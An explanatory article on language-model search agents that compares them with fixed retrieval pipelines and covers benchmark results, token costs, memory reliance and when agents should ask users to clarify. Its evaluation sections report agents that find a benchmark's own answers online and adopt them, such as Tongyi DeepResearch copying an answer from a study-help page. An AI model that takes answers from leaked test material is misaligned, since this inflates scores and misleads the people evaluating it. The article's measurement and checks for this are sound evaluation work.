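# Agentic retrieval: how language model agents search for themselves, how their errors spread, and how to oversee them

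## What a search agent is and how it differs from a fixed pipeline

A search agent is a language model that looks things up for itself. It receives a question, decides whether it needs to search, writes its own queries, chooses which results to open, and continues until it answers or gives up. Search agents grew out of an older method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds documents and a language model answers from them. RAG usually runs as a fixed pipeline, where a programmer decides in advance when the program searches and how it words the queries. A search agent makes those choices during the run, based on what it has found so far.

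### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state without looking anything up, ends at the date its training stopped. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around this by fetching text when a question is asked. The survey *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) divides RAG into retrieval (finding documents), augmentation (preparing the retrieved text) and generation (writing the answer).

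In the simplest version, someone first collects documents and builds an index of them. A user then asks a question *q*. A component called the retriever scores the documents against *q* and returns the *k* best in ranked order. The program puts the question and those *k* documents into the model's context, which is all the text the model can read at that step. The model then writes an answer *ŷ* = M(*q*, Rₖ(*q*)), where R is the retriever and M is the model.

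Two kinds of retriever appear often in the experiments. BM25, the classic retriever, counts the words that the query and document share and gives rare words more weight. An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, and the network is trained so that texts on the same subject get similar lists. Unlike BM25, it can therefore match "recalled" with "withdrawn from sale".

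Suppose someone asks, "Which laboratory tested the toy that Company A recalled in March?" Answering requires two documents. Company A's recall notice names the toy, the Pebble Pony, but not the laboratory. A test certificate records that Laboratory B tested the Pebble Pony and does not mention Company A or a recall.

The pipeline sends the question to the retriever unchanged. The notice ranks near the top because it shares "Company A", "recalled" and "March" with the query. The certificate shares at most "laboratory" and "tested", as do thousands of other certificates, so it ranks far down the list. With *k* = 5, the model never receives it. The model can report that the documents do not name the laboratory, or it can guess, perhaps picking a laboratory mentioned in one of the other four documents. A better retriever would not help much, because the question does not contain "Pebble Pony",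 the words that link the two documents.

A programmer who expects such questions can add a second round, in which the model extracts the toy's name from the first results and the program searches again. Singh and colleagues classify this kind of multi-hop retrieval as "advanced RAG". But if the programmer has fixed the number of rounds, the system is still a fixed pipeline, because it runs two rounds on every question, even if the question needs none or six.

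### The search loop

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, give a compact formal definition. At step *t* the agent has a history

*h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

in which *q* is the question, the *a*'s are the agent's past actions and the *o*'s are its observations, that is, what came back. From this history it picks the next action *a*ₜ, which must be one of three:

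- search(query), which returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short snippet;
- fetch(page), which returns the full text of one page;
- stop, which ends the run with an answer *ŷ* and the evidence gathered for it.

The process has a finite horizon, meaning a cap on the number of steps. In practice, an ordinary program writes the history into the model's context, the model generates its next action as text, and the program carries out the action and appends the result. If the model gets the format of an action wrong, it receives no result. Yu and colleagues count these errors separately from errors of judgement. The history grows with every page and can outgrow the context in a long run, so many systems summarise or discard older results.

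For the toy question, a successful trajectory (the full record of a run) might look like this.

| Step | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search("Company A toy recall March") | Five results; the second is Company A's recall notice |
| 2 | fetch(recall notice) | The toy is the Pebble Pony, model PP-2 |
| 3 | search("Pebble Pony PP-2 safety test certificate") | Four shop listings and one test certificate |
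| 4 | fetch(test certificate) | Laboratory B tested model PP-2 |
| 5 | stop | Answer: Laboratory B, with the notice and the certificate as evidence |

Nobody could have written the query in step 3 before step 2, because it contains a name that came only from the notice. Only the loop can make such a query, since the pipeline has no step for it. This dependence on earlier results also lets errors propagate. If the agent had picked the wrong toy in step 2, steps 3 and 4 would have run just as smoothly but led to the wrong laboratory.

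The three actions are a convention, and other sets work too. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), for instance, describes an agent that explores a document collection with terminal tools and no search index. The definition also allows different forms of answer. Yu and colleagues use the same three actions for deep research agents, which write a long report with citations instead of a short answer. The standard of success is different for a report, which has to be grounded in the retrieved pages, be consistent across them and cover the whole request.

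### How control passed to the model

Patrick Lewis and colleagues named RAG in a 2020 paper that joined a Wikipedia retriever to a text generator and trained the two together. The model did not control when to search. In 2021 OpenAI's WebGPT gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it on human demonstrations and preferences, so that the model itself issued queries and followed links. ReAct, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues (2022), got similar behaviour largely from a prompt. The model wrote a line of reasoning, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, then read the result and reasoned again. Most search agents still work this way. Self-RAG, by Akari Asai and colleagues (2024), trained a model to emit special markers that signal whether it needs a passage and whether the passage supports what it has written.

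Search-R1 (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that searches while it reasons. The model is rewarded when its final answer is right, without being shown which queries to write. Early models trained this way did poorly on hard questions. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model made fewer than two searches per question and answered about 10% correctly with the better of the paper's main retrievers. A later training method, *CAFE* (2026), raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same questions from 4.4% to 7.7%, under a stricter rule that counts only exact matches. These models are small, and large commercial ones do far better.

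Companies also built the loop into products called "deep research". Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* offers such an agent to outside developers and announces it for Google Search, NotebookLM and the Gemini app.

### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

Researchers evaluate search agents mainly on two related test sets. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published the first, BrowseComp, in 2025. It has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography, which agents answer by searching the open web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote the questions and checked that the models available at the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, could not solve them. A typical question describes its target through several obscure clues. The answer may be hard to find, but it is short, so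 a second language model can easily grade the agent's answer by comparing it with the reference.

About a year and a half later, the best agents answer nine in ten questions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), lists these figures, each the highest across all effort settings.

| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
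| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

The first two differ by about nine questions out of 1,266, too few to rank one above the other. The table shows the standings as of September. Newer models have come out since, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has passed Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of AI ability.

A BrowseComp score also measures the whole system, not just the model. Steel.dev keeps a public list of results with the set-up behind each. On that list, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 92.2% with four copies working in parallel and 90.4% with one. For Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, changing only how old search results were handled raised the score from 69.0% to 78.6%, a larger difference than that between most neighbouring models on the list.

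A search agent tested on the open web can also find the test's answers there. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check caught three more "unintended solutions". For the multi-agent version, Anthropic flagged eleven such solutions, blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the system still answered eight correctly. The correction is small, but it covers only the shortcuts that the check could detect.

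Live search results also change from week to week, so two laboratories that test their agents a month apart are not running the same experiment. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to fix this problem. It pairs 830 of the BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents that every agent searches.

BrowseComp came with answers but no source pages, so Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and had it find pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 questions on which o3 failed and another 137 because of unreachable pages. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours on the remaining 1,005, marking the exact passages that justified each clue and searching for replacements where something was missing. This left 830 questions. Each has on average 6.1 evidence documents, which support some part of the reasoning, and 2.9 gold documents,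 which contain the answer. A gold document may only imply the answer. If the question is how many papers someone has published, for example, it could be a page that lists seven. To make the search hard, Chen and colleagues also split each question into about seven simpler queries, ran them through Google and added the results as distractors.

The labels let an experimenter test how well a model finds documents separately from how well it reads them. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly when it was given all the labelled documents. When it had to search for them with the best retriever, it answered 35.42% correctly, so most of its failures came from the search.

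The questions kept in BrowseComp-Plus may be easier than BrowseComp as a whole, because o3 or a student could find evidence for them when given the answer. Its collection of 100,000 documents is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of other web text and reported that their conclusions held, but they tested only two of their weakest agents on the enlarged collection. (That collection has 9.8 million documents, which is nearly a hundred times the original, not ten times as they state.) A newer version described in *CORE* (2026) uses BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million documents.

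### Five decisions

In the loop, the model makes five decisions that a programmer makes in advance in a fixed pipeline: whether to search, what to ask, what to open, whether the evidence is sufficient, and when to stop. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a search tool that returned five results, each cut to its first 512 tokens (word fragments). Their measurements relate to all five decisions.

An agent that can choose whether to search can save time and money by skipping unnecessary searches, but it can also answer from memory when it should have searched. Qwen3-32B, an open model, averaged 0.94 searches per question even though the prompt told it to use the search tool, so it answered some questions without searching. It scored 10.36% with the best retriever. The same model scored 83.25% when it was given the labelled documents, so it could read the evidence well enough but did little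 searching for it.

The choice of query matters most on questions like the toy recall, where the useful words only appear during the search. Chen and colleagues compared the share of evidence documents a retriever finds when the query is the entire question, as in a simple pipeline, with the share GPT-5 finds when it writes its own queries.

| Retriever | Whole question, top 5 results | Whole question, top 100 results | GPT-5 with its own queries |
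|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 79.0% |

GPT-5 made 22 or 23 searches per question and received about 110 results, counting repeats, so the fair comparison is with the top 100. The agent still finds far more, especially with BM25, which depends entirely on having the right words. Part of the gap may come from memory, since a model that already suspects the answer can search for it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this possibility by deleting the evidence from the collection. Still, bad queries are common. Yu and colleagues describe agents that issue vague queries or repeat a failed one almost unchanged.

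An agent needs to open pages because a snippet may not contain the fact it is looking for. For 13.5% of the questions, the first 512 tokens of the gold documents did not include the answer. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for reading whole documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, and it used the tool less than twice per question. Qwen3-32B opened a document on roughly one question in four and gained just over one point. Yu and colleagues call this habit surface-level skimming. The agent keeps rewording its queries, or gives up, when it should have opened a page. On the live web, agents also run into dead links and pages that block automated readers.

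Whether the evidence suffices is the hardest of the five to get right, because the loop has no signal that the agent has found enough. In the toy example, a certificate for an earlier model of the Pebble Pony would look nearly as good as the correct one. An agent with good judgment can keep checking until the model number matches, but one with poor judgment accepts the wrong certificate or overlooks the right page already in its context. Yu and colleagues list the second error as observation neglect. Chen and colleagues had agents state their confidence in each answer and computed the calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the better retriever, the error was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1. For a user who relies on the stated confidence, that difference may matter as much as accuracy.

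An agent's decision about when to stop searching affects both the length of a run and its result. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Moving from low to high raised its searches per question from about 2 to about 24 and its accuracy from 13.37% to 34.58%. The setting also changes how much the model reasons, so we can't attribute the whole gain to longer searching. Yu and colleagues describe some agents that stop before they have all the evidence, typically on questions that require a complete count, and others that keep reading pages of little relevance instead of backtracking. To limit the second problem, programmers set a hard limit on the run. In *LiveBrowseComp*, an agent that reaches the maximum number of steps or fills its context is told to give a final answer from whatever it has gathered.

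## Deciding whether to give the agent control of retrieval

Giving a model control of retrieval uses more tokens and time, and the model can make mistakes in each decision it takes over. Whether it is worth doing depends mostly on the questions users will ask.

### Four designs

The simplest design has no retrieval. The model answers from what it learned in training, which works for stable, well-known facts and for tasks that need no outside information, such as rewording a paragraph. This design fails on questions about recent events or private information, and it gives the user no source to check.

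A fixed pipeline suits questions whose wording is enough to find the right document, such as a question about a clause in a contract or a setting in a manual. It costs about the same for every question. When it fails, a programmer can rerun the retrieval step alone and check what it returned.

A router is a component, often a small classifier, that reads each question and sends it down one of several routes. It suits systems where most questions are easy and a few are hard. But it has to choose a route before the system retrieves anything, and it can misjudge a question from its wording. For example, the toy-recall question looks like a simple lookup but needs two documents.

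A full search agent suits questions where the next query depends on the last result, or where nobody can predict how many steps the answer will take. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives similar advice, as a rule of thumb rather than a measured result: standard RAG for simple factual lookups, and agentic RAG for multi-hop or ambiguous questions.

A router saves more time when its routes differ more in speed. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, gives figures for Adaptive-RAG, a 2024 system that chooses between no retrieval, one retrieval and several. The three routes take 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds per question, and the router sends them 9%, 53% and 38% of the questions. The average is therefore about 12 seconds, less than half the time the slowest route takes. Nearly all of that saving comes from keeping simple questions off the slowest route.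 Answering the easiest 9% from memory instead of using one retrieval lowers the average by only about a quarter of a second, and it leaves those users without sources.

### Agentic and fixed retrieval on the same data

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed pipeline with an agent on the same document collections. The pipeline had a router, a module that rewrote every query, a retriever and a reranker (a small model that re-sorts the retrieved documents by relevance). The agent's only tool was retrieval, and it could retrieve documents, reword the query, retrieve again or answer. The four datasets were FiQA (finance questions), Natural Questions (general questions), FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) and CQADupStack-English (posts from a grammar forum).

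Ferrazzi and colleagues first tested how well each system decided when to retrieve. For three of the datasets, they mixed 500 relevant queries with 500 off-topic ones. They measured F1, which combines recall (the share of relevant queries that triggered retrieval) with precision (the share of retrievals that were for relevant queries). The agent scored slightly higher on finance (98.8 against 95.7) and grammar (99.8 against 96.6), but much lower on FEVER (64.6 against 87.9).

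On FEVER, the agent appears to have erred mostly by skipping retrieval when it was needed, although Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the result to unnecessary retrieval. They report a recall of 49.3% and an F1 of 64.6, which imply a precision of about 94%. The agent therefore skipped retrieval on about 250 of the 500 claims it should have checked, and retrieved needlessly on only about 17 of the off-topic queries. Skipping retrieval is the more serious mistake in a fact-checking system, because the user gets a verdict that isn't based on any source.

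The second test compared queries. The scores below are NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Dataset | Question left unchanged | Pipeline rewrites every query | Agent rewrites as it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| FEVER | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| CQADupStack-English | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |

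The agent has the best average, mostly because of its score on Natural Questions. On finance and grammar, both systems would have done better by leaving the question unchanged.

In the third test, the pipeline used its reranker, and the agent could search again if the first results looked poor. With rewriting, the pipeline scored 51.0 on finance and 48.0 on grammar, while the agent scored 43.4 and 44.4. The agent searched again only 10% of the time, and when it did, 53% of the documents were the same as before. A programmer can easily fix this by putting a reranker inside the agent's search tool, as Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend.

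To get these mixed results, the agent used on average 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long.

But the comparison covers only one kind of question. Each query had between 1.2 and 2.6 relevant documents on average, so most needed one good search, and an agent that rarely repeats its search works much like a pipeline. Ferrazzi and colleagues also scored mainly the retrieved documents. They graded final answers only to compare larger and smaller models, so their results don't show which design answers more questions correctly. The BrowseComp-Plus results showed that the agent has a large advantage in retrieval on questions with several obscure clues.

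An agent also has little to gain from searching when the model can already answer most of the questions correctly. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent from Alibaba, on medical exam questions with and without web search. On MedQA, search raised its score from 89.0% to 91.3%, using an average of 6.6 turns per question. On the harder MedXpertQA, search raised its score from 28.5% to 40.6%, using about 10 turns per question.

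This suggests starting with a fixed pipeline and a good reranker, then examining the searches that fail. If the missing document could only have been found using words from another document, that is a reason to give the agent control of retrieval.

### What a long run costs

Let *c* be the number of tokens in the instructions and question, *d* the number each round adds to the history, and *T* the number of times the program calls the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program sends the whole history every time. Call number *t* reads *c* + (*t* − 1)*d* tokens, and the run as a whole reads

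*T*·*c* + *d*·*T*(*T* − 1)/2.

With *c* = 1,000, *d* = 3,000 and *T* = 20, that comes to 590,000 tokens. A pipeline that retrieves once and adds 3,000 tokens of results reads 4,000 tokens, about 1/150 as many. Because of the squared term, a run of 40 calls reads about four times as many tokens as a run of 20.

With prompt caching, a provider can charge less for this rereading by reusing its stored computation when a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, 0.1 times to read it back. In the 20-call run, only 58,000 tokens are new and the other 532,000 are repeats, so the input bill is 58,000 × 1.25 + 532,000 × 0.1 = 125,700 tokens at the normal price. That is 79% less than without caching, but still about 31 times the cost of the single retrieval. These figures leave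 out the tokens the model writes. The stored text can also expire if the run pauses for more than five minutes, for instance while a person approves a step.

Caching lowers the price of repeated input but not the amount, so repeated input accounts for most of the cost of long runs. In *Cache Engineering for Agents*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that cache reads made up 82.4% of the total cost in their experiments.

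In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured how much caching saved on research tasks with four commercial models, running 40 sessions for each model and caching method. With the best method for each model, caching cut the cost by between 41% and 80%. But every session began with a 10,000-token set of instructions, and caching those alone saved about as much as caching everything. A system with a 1,000-token prompt would have to get most of its savings from caching the history. Lumer and colleagues also warn against putting a timestamp or user name at the start of the prompt, because any change there means that everything after it must be processed again.

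Many builders delete old search results to keep the history short, but this can raise costs. Deleting text from the middle of the history changes what comes before all the later text, so the provider has to process that later text again at full price. Fu and colleagues tested this on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Keeping only the latest 12 tool results cost 1.85 times as much as keeping everything. Summarising the history once it reached 48,000 tokens saved about 7% but lowered accuracy by five points.

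Their own method leaves the text as it is and removes old results directly from the stored computation. On BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.9% at 11.4 cents per question with this method, compared with 57.5% at 13.1 cents when summarising at 96,000 tokens. The method requires control over the software that runs the model, so only those who host their own model can use it. The choice of model affected cost more. MiniMax-M2.7, another open model, scored 58.9% at 5.2 cents per question with ordinary summarising.

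### When searching spoils a right answer

Extra rounds of retrieval are worth running only if they find something useful. *NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes a case where they mostly did not. It has 252 questions, each with a photo, that users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu had asked one another, such as what is wrong with a plant or whether a piece of jewellery is genuine. Jiang and colleagues had the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answer first from the photo and its own knowledge, then as an agent with web search, page visits and image search.

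| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 62 | 28 |
| Wrong without search | 33 | 129 |

Accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 37.7%, because search corrected 33 errors but introduced 28 new ones. Those 28 were nearly a third of the questions that the model had answered correctly without search. The same agent set-up gained 14 to 43 points on the other visual test sets that Jiang and colleagues tried, which suggests that the problem was with these questions and not with the agent in general.

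The agent found useful evidence in only 2 of 1,623 web searches (0.12%) and 19 of 334 page visits (5.69%). Opening a page was nearly 50 times as likely to turn up useful evidence as running a search, yet the agent ran about five searches for every page it opened. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the relevant knowledge is in Chinese forum posts and specialist communities that the search tools cover poorly. They also had a model classify the agent's 157 wrong answers, and it attributed 111 of them to the agent settling on an early guess and then searching for support.

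Search may not have caused all 33 corrections. The 21 useful results are too few to explain them all, unless image searches, which those rates leave out, supplied the rest. Some of the corrections, and some of the 28 new errors, may be due to chance on a second attempt. If search had no effect either way, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 28 would still occur about 60% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also used this model's answers to judge difficulty when they selected the questions. So the two-point gain is not evidence that search helps here, nor does it prove that search is useless.

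### How much the agent already knew

An agent can score high on a search benchmark while hardly needing to search. *LiveBrowseComp*, by Fan and colleagues (May 2026), begins with three tests of this on older benchmarks.

In the first test, Fan and colleagues removed all tools and gave each model four attempts at every question, counting it as solved if any answer was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp. Across six models and four test sets, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. Scores would be lower with a single attempt, which gives fewer chances for a lucky guess, but people wrote these questions so that the answers would be hard to find on the web.

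Models with similar final scores can therefore gain very different amounts from search. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points with them, reaching 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points, reaching 69.8%.

For the second test, Fan and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, whose labels let them delete every document that supported an answer. The search tool still worked, but it could return only irrelevant or misleading documents. All six models did worse with this tool than with no search at all. On average, the share of questions they solved in four attempts fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

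In the third test, Fan and colleagues examined the agents' trajectories and traced where the key information in each query had first appeared. In every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When an agent did retrieve supporting evidence, it used that evidence within the next three rounds between 24.7% (GLM-5.1) and 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of the time.

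Fan and colleagues conclude that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess. They call this intrinsic knowledge dependence. They think a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing.

That last point is doubtful. Suppose a model's guess has a 25% chance of being right, and a search of the collection finds apparent support for 80% of right guesses and 5% of wrong ones. If the search finds no support, the chance that the guess is right falls to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but the chance falls whenever true claims are easier to support than false ones. Dropping the guess is therefore reasonable, and it is a mistake only because someone has secretly removed the documents. For a user, the best reply would often be "possibly X, but I could not confirm it", and a score that counts only right answers gives no credit for that caution.

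The two conditions differ in their prompts as well as their evidence. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best answer and to make an educated guess when uncertain. The standard search prompt told them to cross-check their sources and avoid "unsupported speculation". Some of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% may therefore be due to models following instructions. The misleading documents could account for another part, since they give a model wrong answers that it would not have seen in the closed-book test. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to use the same prompt in both conditions and count abstentions separately from wrong answers.

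The trajectory results also have a milder interpretation. People research difficult questions by forming a hypothesis and then searching for it, which is a fault only when they ignore contrary results. Each BrowseComp-Plus question has about six evidence documents, so an unused document may have repeated something the agent already had. The low rate of document use is still worrying, and it is consistent with the observation neglect that Yu and colleagues found.

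The new benchmark gives stronger evidence. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before Fan and colleagues built it. They drew the facts from public records of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and discarded widely reported events. They then had three people try each question, and dropped it if any of the three solved it within 30 minutes.

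Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, which is true of nine of the eleven models. In the full results, the drops range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but beat five of the other six open models on the new questions.

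The new questions could simply be harder, so Fan and colleagues had people who had not written them try both sets. They solved 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp, in similar times. This is good evidence that the two sets are equally hard for people, but weaker evidence that they are equally hard for agents, which all used one search service. If that service covers recent, obscure pages badly, agents would lose points on the new questions for reasons unrelated to memory. The size of the drop is therefore an uncertain measure of how much memory had helped. The experiment does establish that a BrowseComp score reflects both what a model already knows and what it finds by searching, in proportions that differ from model to model.

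### Measuring what search adds

A builder can separate the two with a few extra runs, on questions like those the system will really face.

1. Run the model closed-book. Apart from the tools, keep the prompt the same as the agent's, including what it says about guessing, and report the average over attempts as well as the share solved at least once.
2. Run a fixed pipeline with a reranker on the same questions. The closed-book run shows what retrieval adds, and this one shows what the agent's control adds on top. Record tokens and time for each.
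3. Remove the supporting documents and run the agent again, counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Right answers here come from memory or luck. Wrong ones given with confidence are the real concern, while abstentions are a good sign. This step needs a fixed collection with labelled evidence.
4. Repeat every condition several times and look at individual questions as well as averages. If two closed-book runs already disagree on 40 questions, then 61 changed answers after adding search are less impressive than they look.
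5. Include questions that depend on facts newer than the model's training, and replace them regularly. The LiveBrowseComp questions date from the spring, so newer models may already know some of the answers.
6. Check whether the agent found the test's own answers online.

Anthropic flagged cases of the last risk in its own BrowseComp runs, and Wang and colleagues found it on all six medical test sets they examined. In one run, Tongyi DeepResearch opened a study-help page that contained the exam question and its answer, then abandoned its earlier reasoning and adopted that answer. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, the agent retrieved both question and answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

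The effect on scores is smaller than those rates suggest. Gemini Deep Research scored 99% on its 100 questions with search and 97% without. Leaving the 507 exposed questions out of MedMCQA lowers Tongyi DeepResearch's score from 87% to about 85%. Wang and colleagues report a maximum inflation of 4%, on a 149-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. That figure comes from comparing the score on the whole subset with the score on the questions for which no benchmark-related link came up, and those questions may be harder. Only three of the 149 questions had their answers exposed, and leaving them out lowers the score by about 1.5 points.

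Wang and colleagues detected exposure by comparing the question's wording with the text of every page the agent retrieved, and having a second model judge whether the page also contained the answer. On one test set with human labels, the second model identified 83% of the exposed answers with no false alarms. The check requires the agent's full trajectory, which many commercial agents do not provide. Limiting the agent to trusted sources helps only if the test was not drawn from those sources. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, exposed no answers on the 100 MedQA questions, but its exposure rate was 78% on a test built from PubMed articles. Private questions are safer, as is a closed collection that the experimenter has already searched for the test's text.

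## Getting good queries from the agent

A search agent can read only what its queries return. To write a useful query, it has to interpret the user's request, split it into parts, choose where to search, word the query, and reword it if the results are poor.

### Ambiguous requests

Suppose Company A recalled two toys in March, the Pebble Pony and another, and the user means the other one. An agent that opens the Pebble Pony notice will finish its search without trouble and name a real laboratory, with good sources, but its answer will be about the wrong toy.

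*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark of requests like this. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 ambiguous points. Tao and colleagues started from clear questions that take several searches to answer, then replaced or removed details so that more than one candidate fitted, or none did.

| Kind of ambiguity | Points | Example |
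|---|---|---|
| Entity: several things fit the description | 176 | An award-winning game by the studio Pathea, which has two |
| Factual error: the description is false | 125 | The country known as the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname that no country has |
| Version: the answer depends on a date or edition | 109 | A spring football match in which a player came on as a substitute, when he did so twice |
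| Criteria: the standard of comparison is missing | 53 | A city in the "top three" for beer festivals, either in China or in the world |

At each step the agent can search, ask the user or answer. A second model plays the user and gives a prepared clue if the agent asks about the right thing. For the Pathea question, the clue is the name of the award.

The best of eleven models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when given no hint that the request might be ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.8%. Newer models have come out since. On clear versions of the questions, Doubao scored 71.4% and Gemini 81.0%, so ambiguity lowered their scores by about 28 and 40 points. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* overstates the problem's link to clarification when it attributes the low scores to agents' failure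 to ask for it, because the five models that Tao and colleagues tested on clear questions still missed between 19% and 57% of them.

Adding a warning about ambiguity to the prompt helped agents detect ambiguity more than it helped them answer correctly. Averaged over ten models, the F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but answer accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models all reached. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past the point 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed after at most three searches got past it 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more than three searches, 51.9%. If the points are independent and nothing else goes wrong, an agent that guesses after at most three searches at each of three points in a row gets past all of them 18% of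 the time (0.565³), compared with 81% for one that searches and then asks.

The agents chose when to ask, so this was not a controlled comparison. They probably searched longest at the hardest points, which could explain why longer searches went with slightly worse guesses. The simulated user also always has a clue that is enough to identify the answer, whereas a real user may not remember which award the game won.

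An ambiguity left unresolved at the first step is hard to notice later because the later searches still return results. The later parts of the Pathea question are about the game's predecessor, the predecessor's publisher and another of that publisher's games. An agent that picks *My Time at Portia* when the user meant *My Time at Sandrock* can still find a publisher, a second game and a date. Its later queries all follow from the game it chose, so their results are unlikely to mention *Sandrock*.

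The clearest sign in the trajectory is that the results contain two candidates that fit, and the next query names one of them without giving a reason. The agent can sometimes resolve the ambiguity itself by checking each candidate against the whole request. For instance, the question describes the Pathea game as a sequel, which rules out *Portia* because it came first. If more than one candidate still fits, only the user can say which is right. False descriptions are easier to catch, because the search results contradict them or contain no match.

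### When to ask the user

Asking takes the user's time, so it has to be worth the interruption. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a rule from decision theory. The agent should ask when

E[value of the best action after the reply] − value of the best action now > *c*,

where the expectation E averages over the replies the user might give, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the user means the Pebble Pony, and a right answer earns 10 points while a wrong one loses 10. Answering now earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. Answering after a clear reply earns 10, so asking the user which toy they mean is worthwhile if the inconvenience to them amounts to less than 8 points. If the agent is 95% sure, answering now earns 9 points on average and asking adds only 1. With just two candidates, the agent could also research both toys and report both laboratories,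 which takes a few more searches but doesn't interrupt the user.

The rule also depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that estimates the value of each question before asking it. When users could easily correct its work afterwards, it estimated that asking was not always efficient. This probably applies to a quick lookup, but less to a long report, where the user may not notice a wrong assumption.

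More reasoning does not reliably make an agent ask when it should. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. On DiscoBench, however, raising Doubao's effort from medium to high increased the share of ambiguous points it caught from 37.2% to 47.3%. A builder therefore has to test how reasoning effort affects the system on its own tasks.

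The prompt's description of the user also affects how much the agent's questions help. *LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one version that the user was available for questions, and in another that the user was a busy executive. The more valuable the user's time sounded, the more each question improved the result. When the agent could ask a supervisor, it completed more of the work but gained less from each question.

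When one person supervises several agents, each question an agent asks also takes attention that another task may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that continuing to search saves that attention, but every failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. The agent therefore has more reason to ask after each failed search. It can work on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply.

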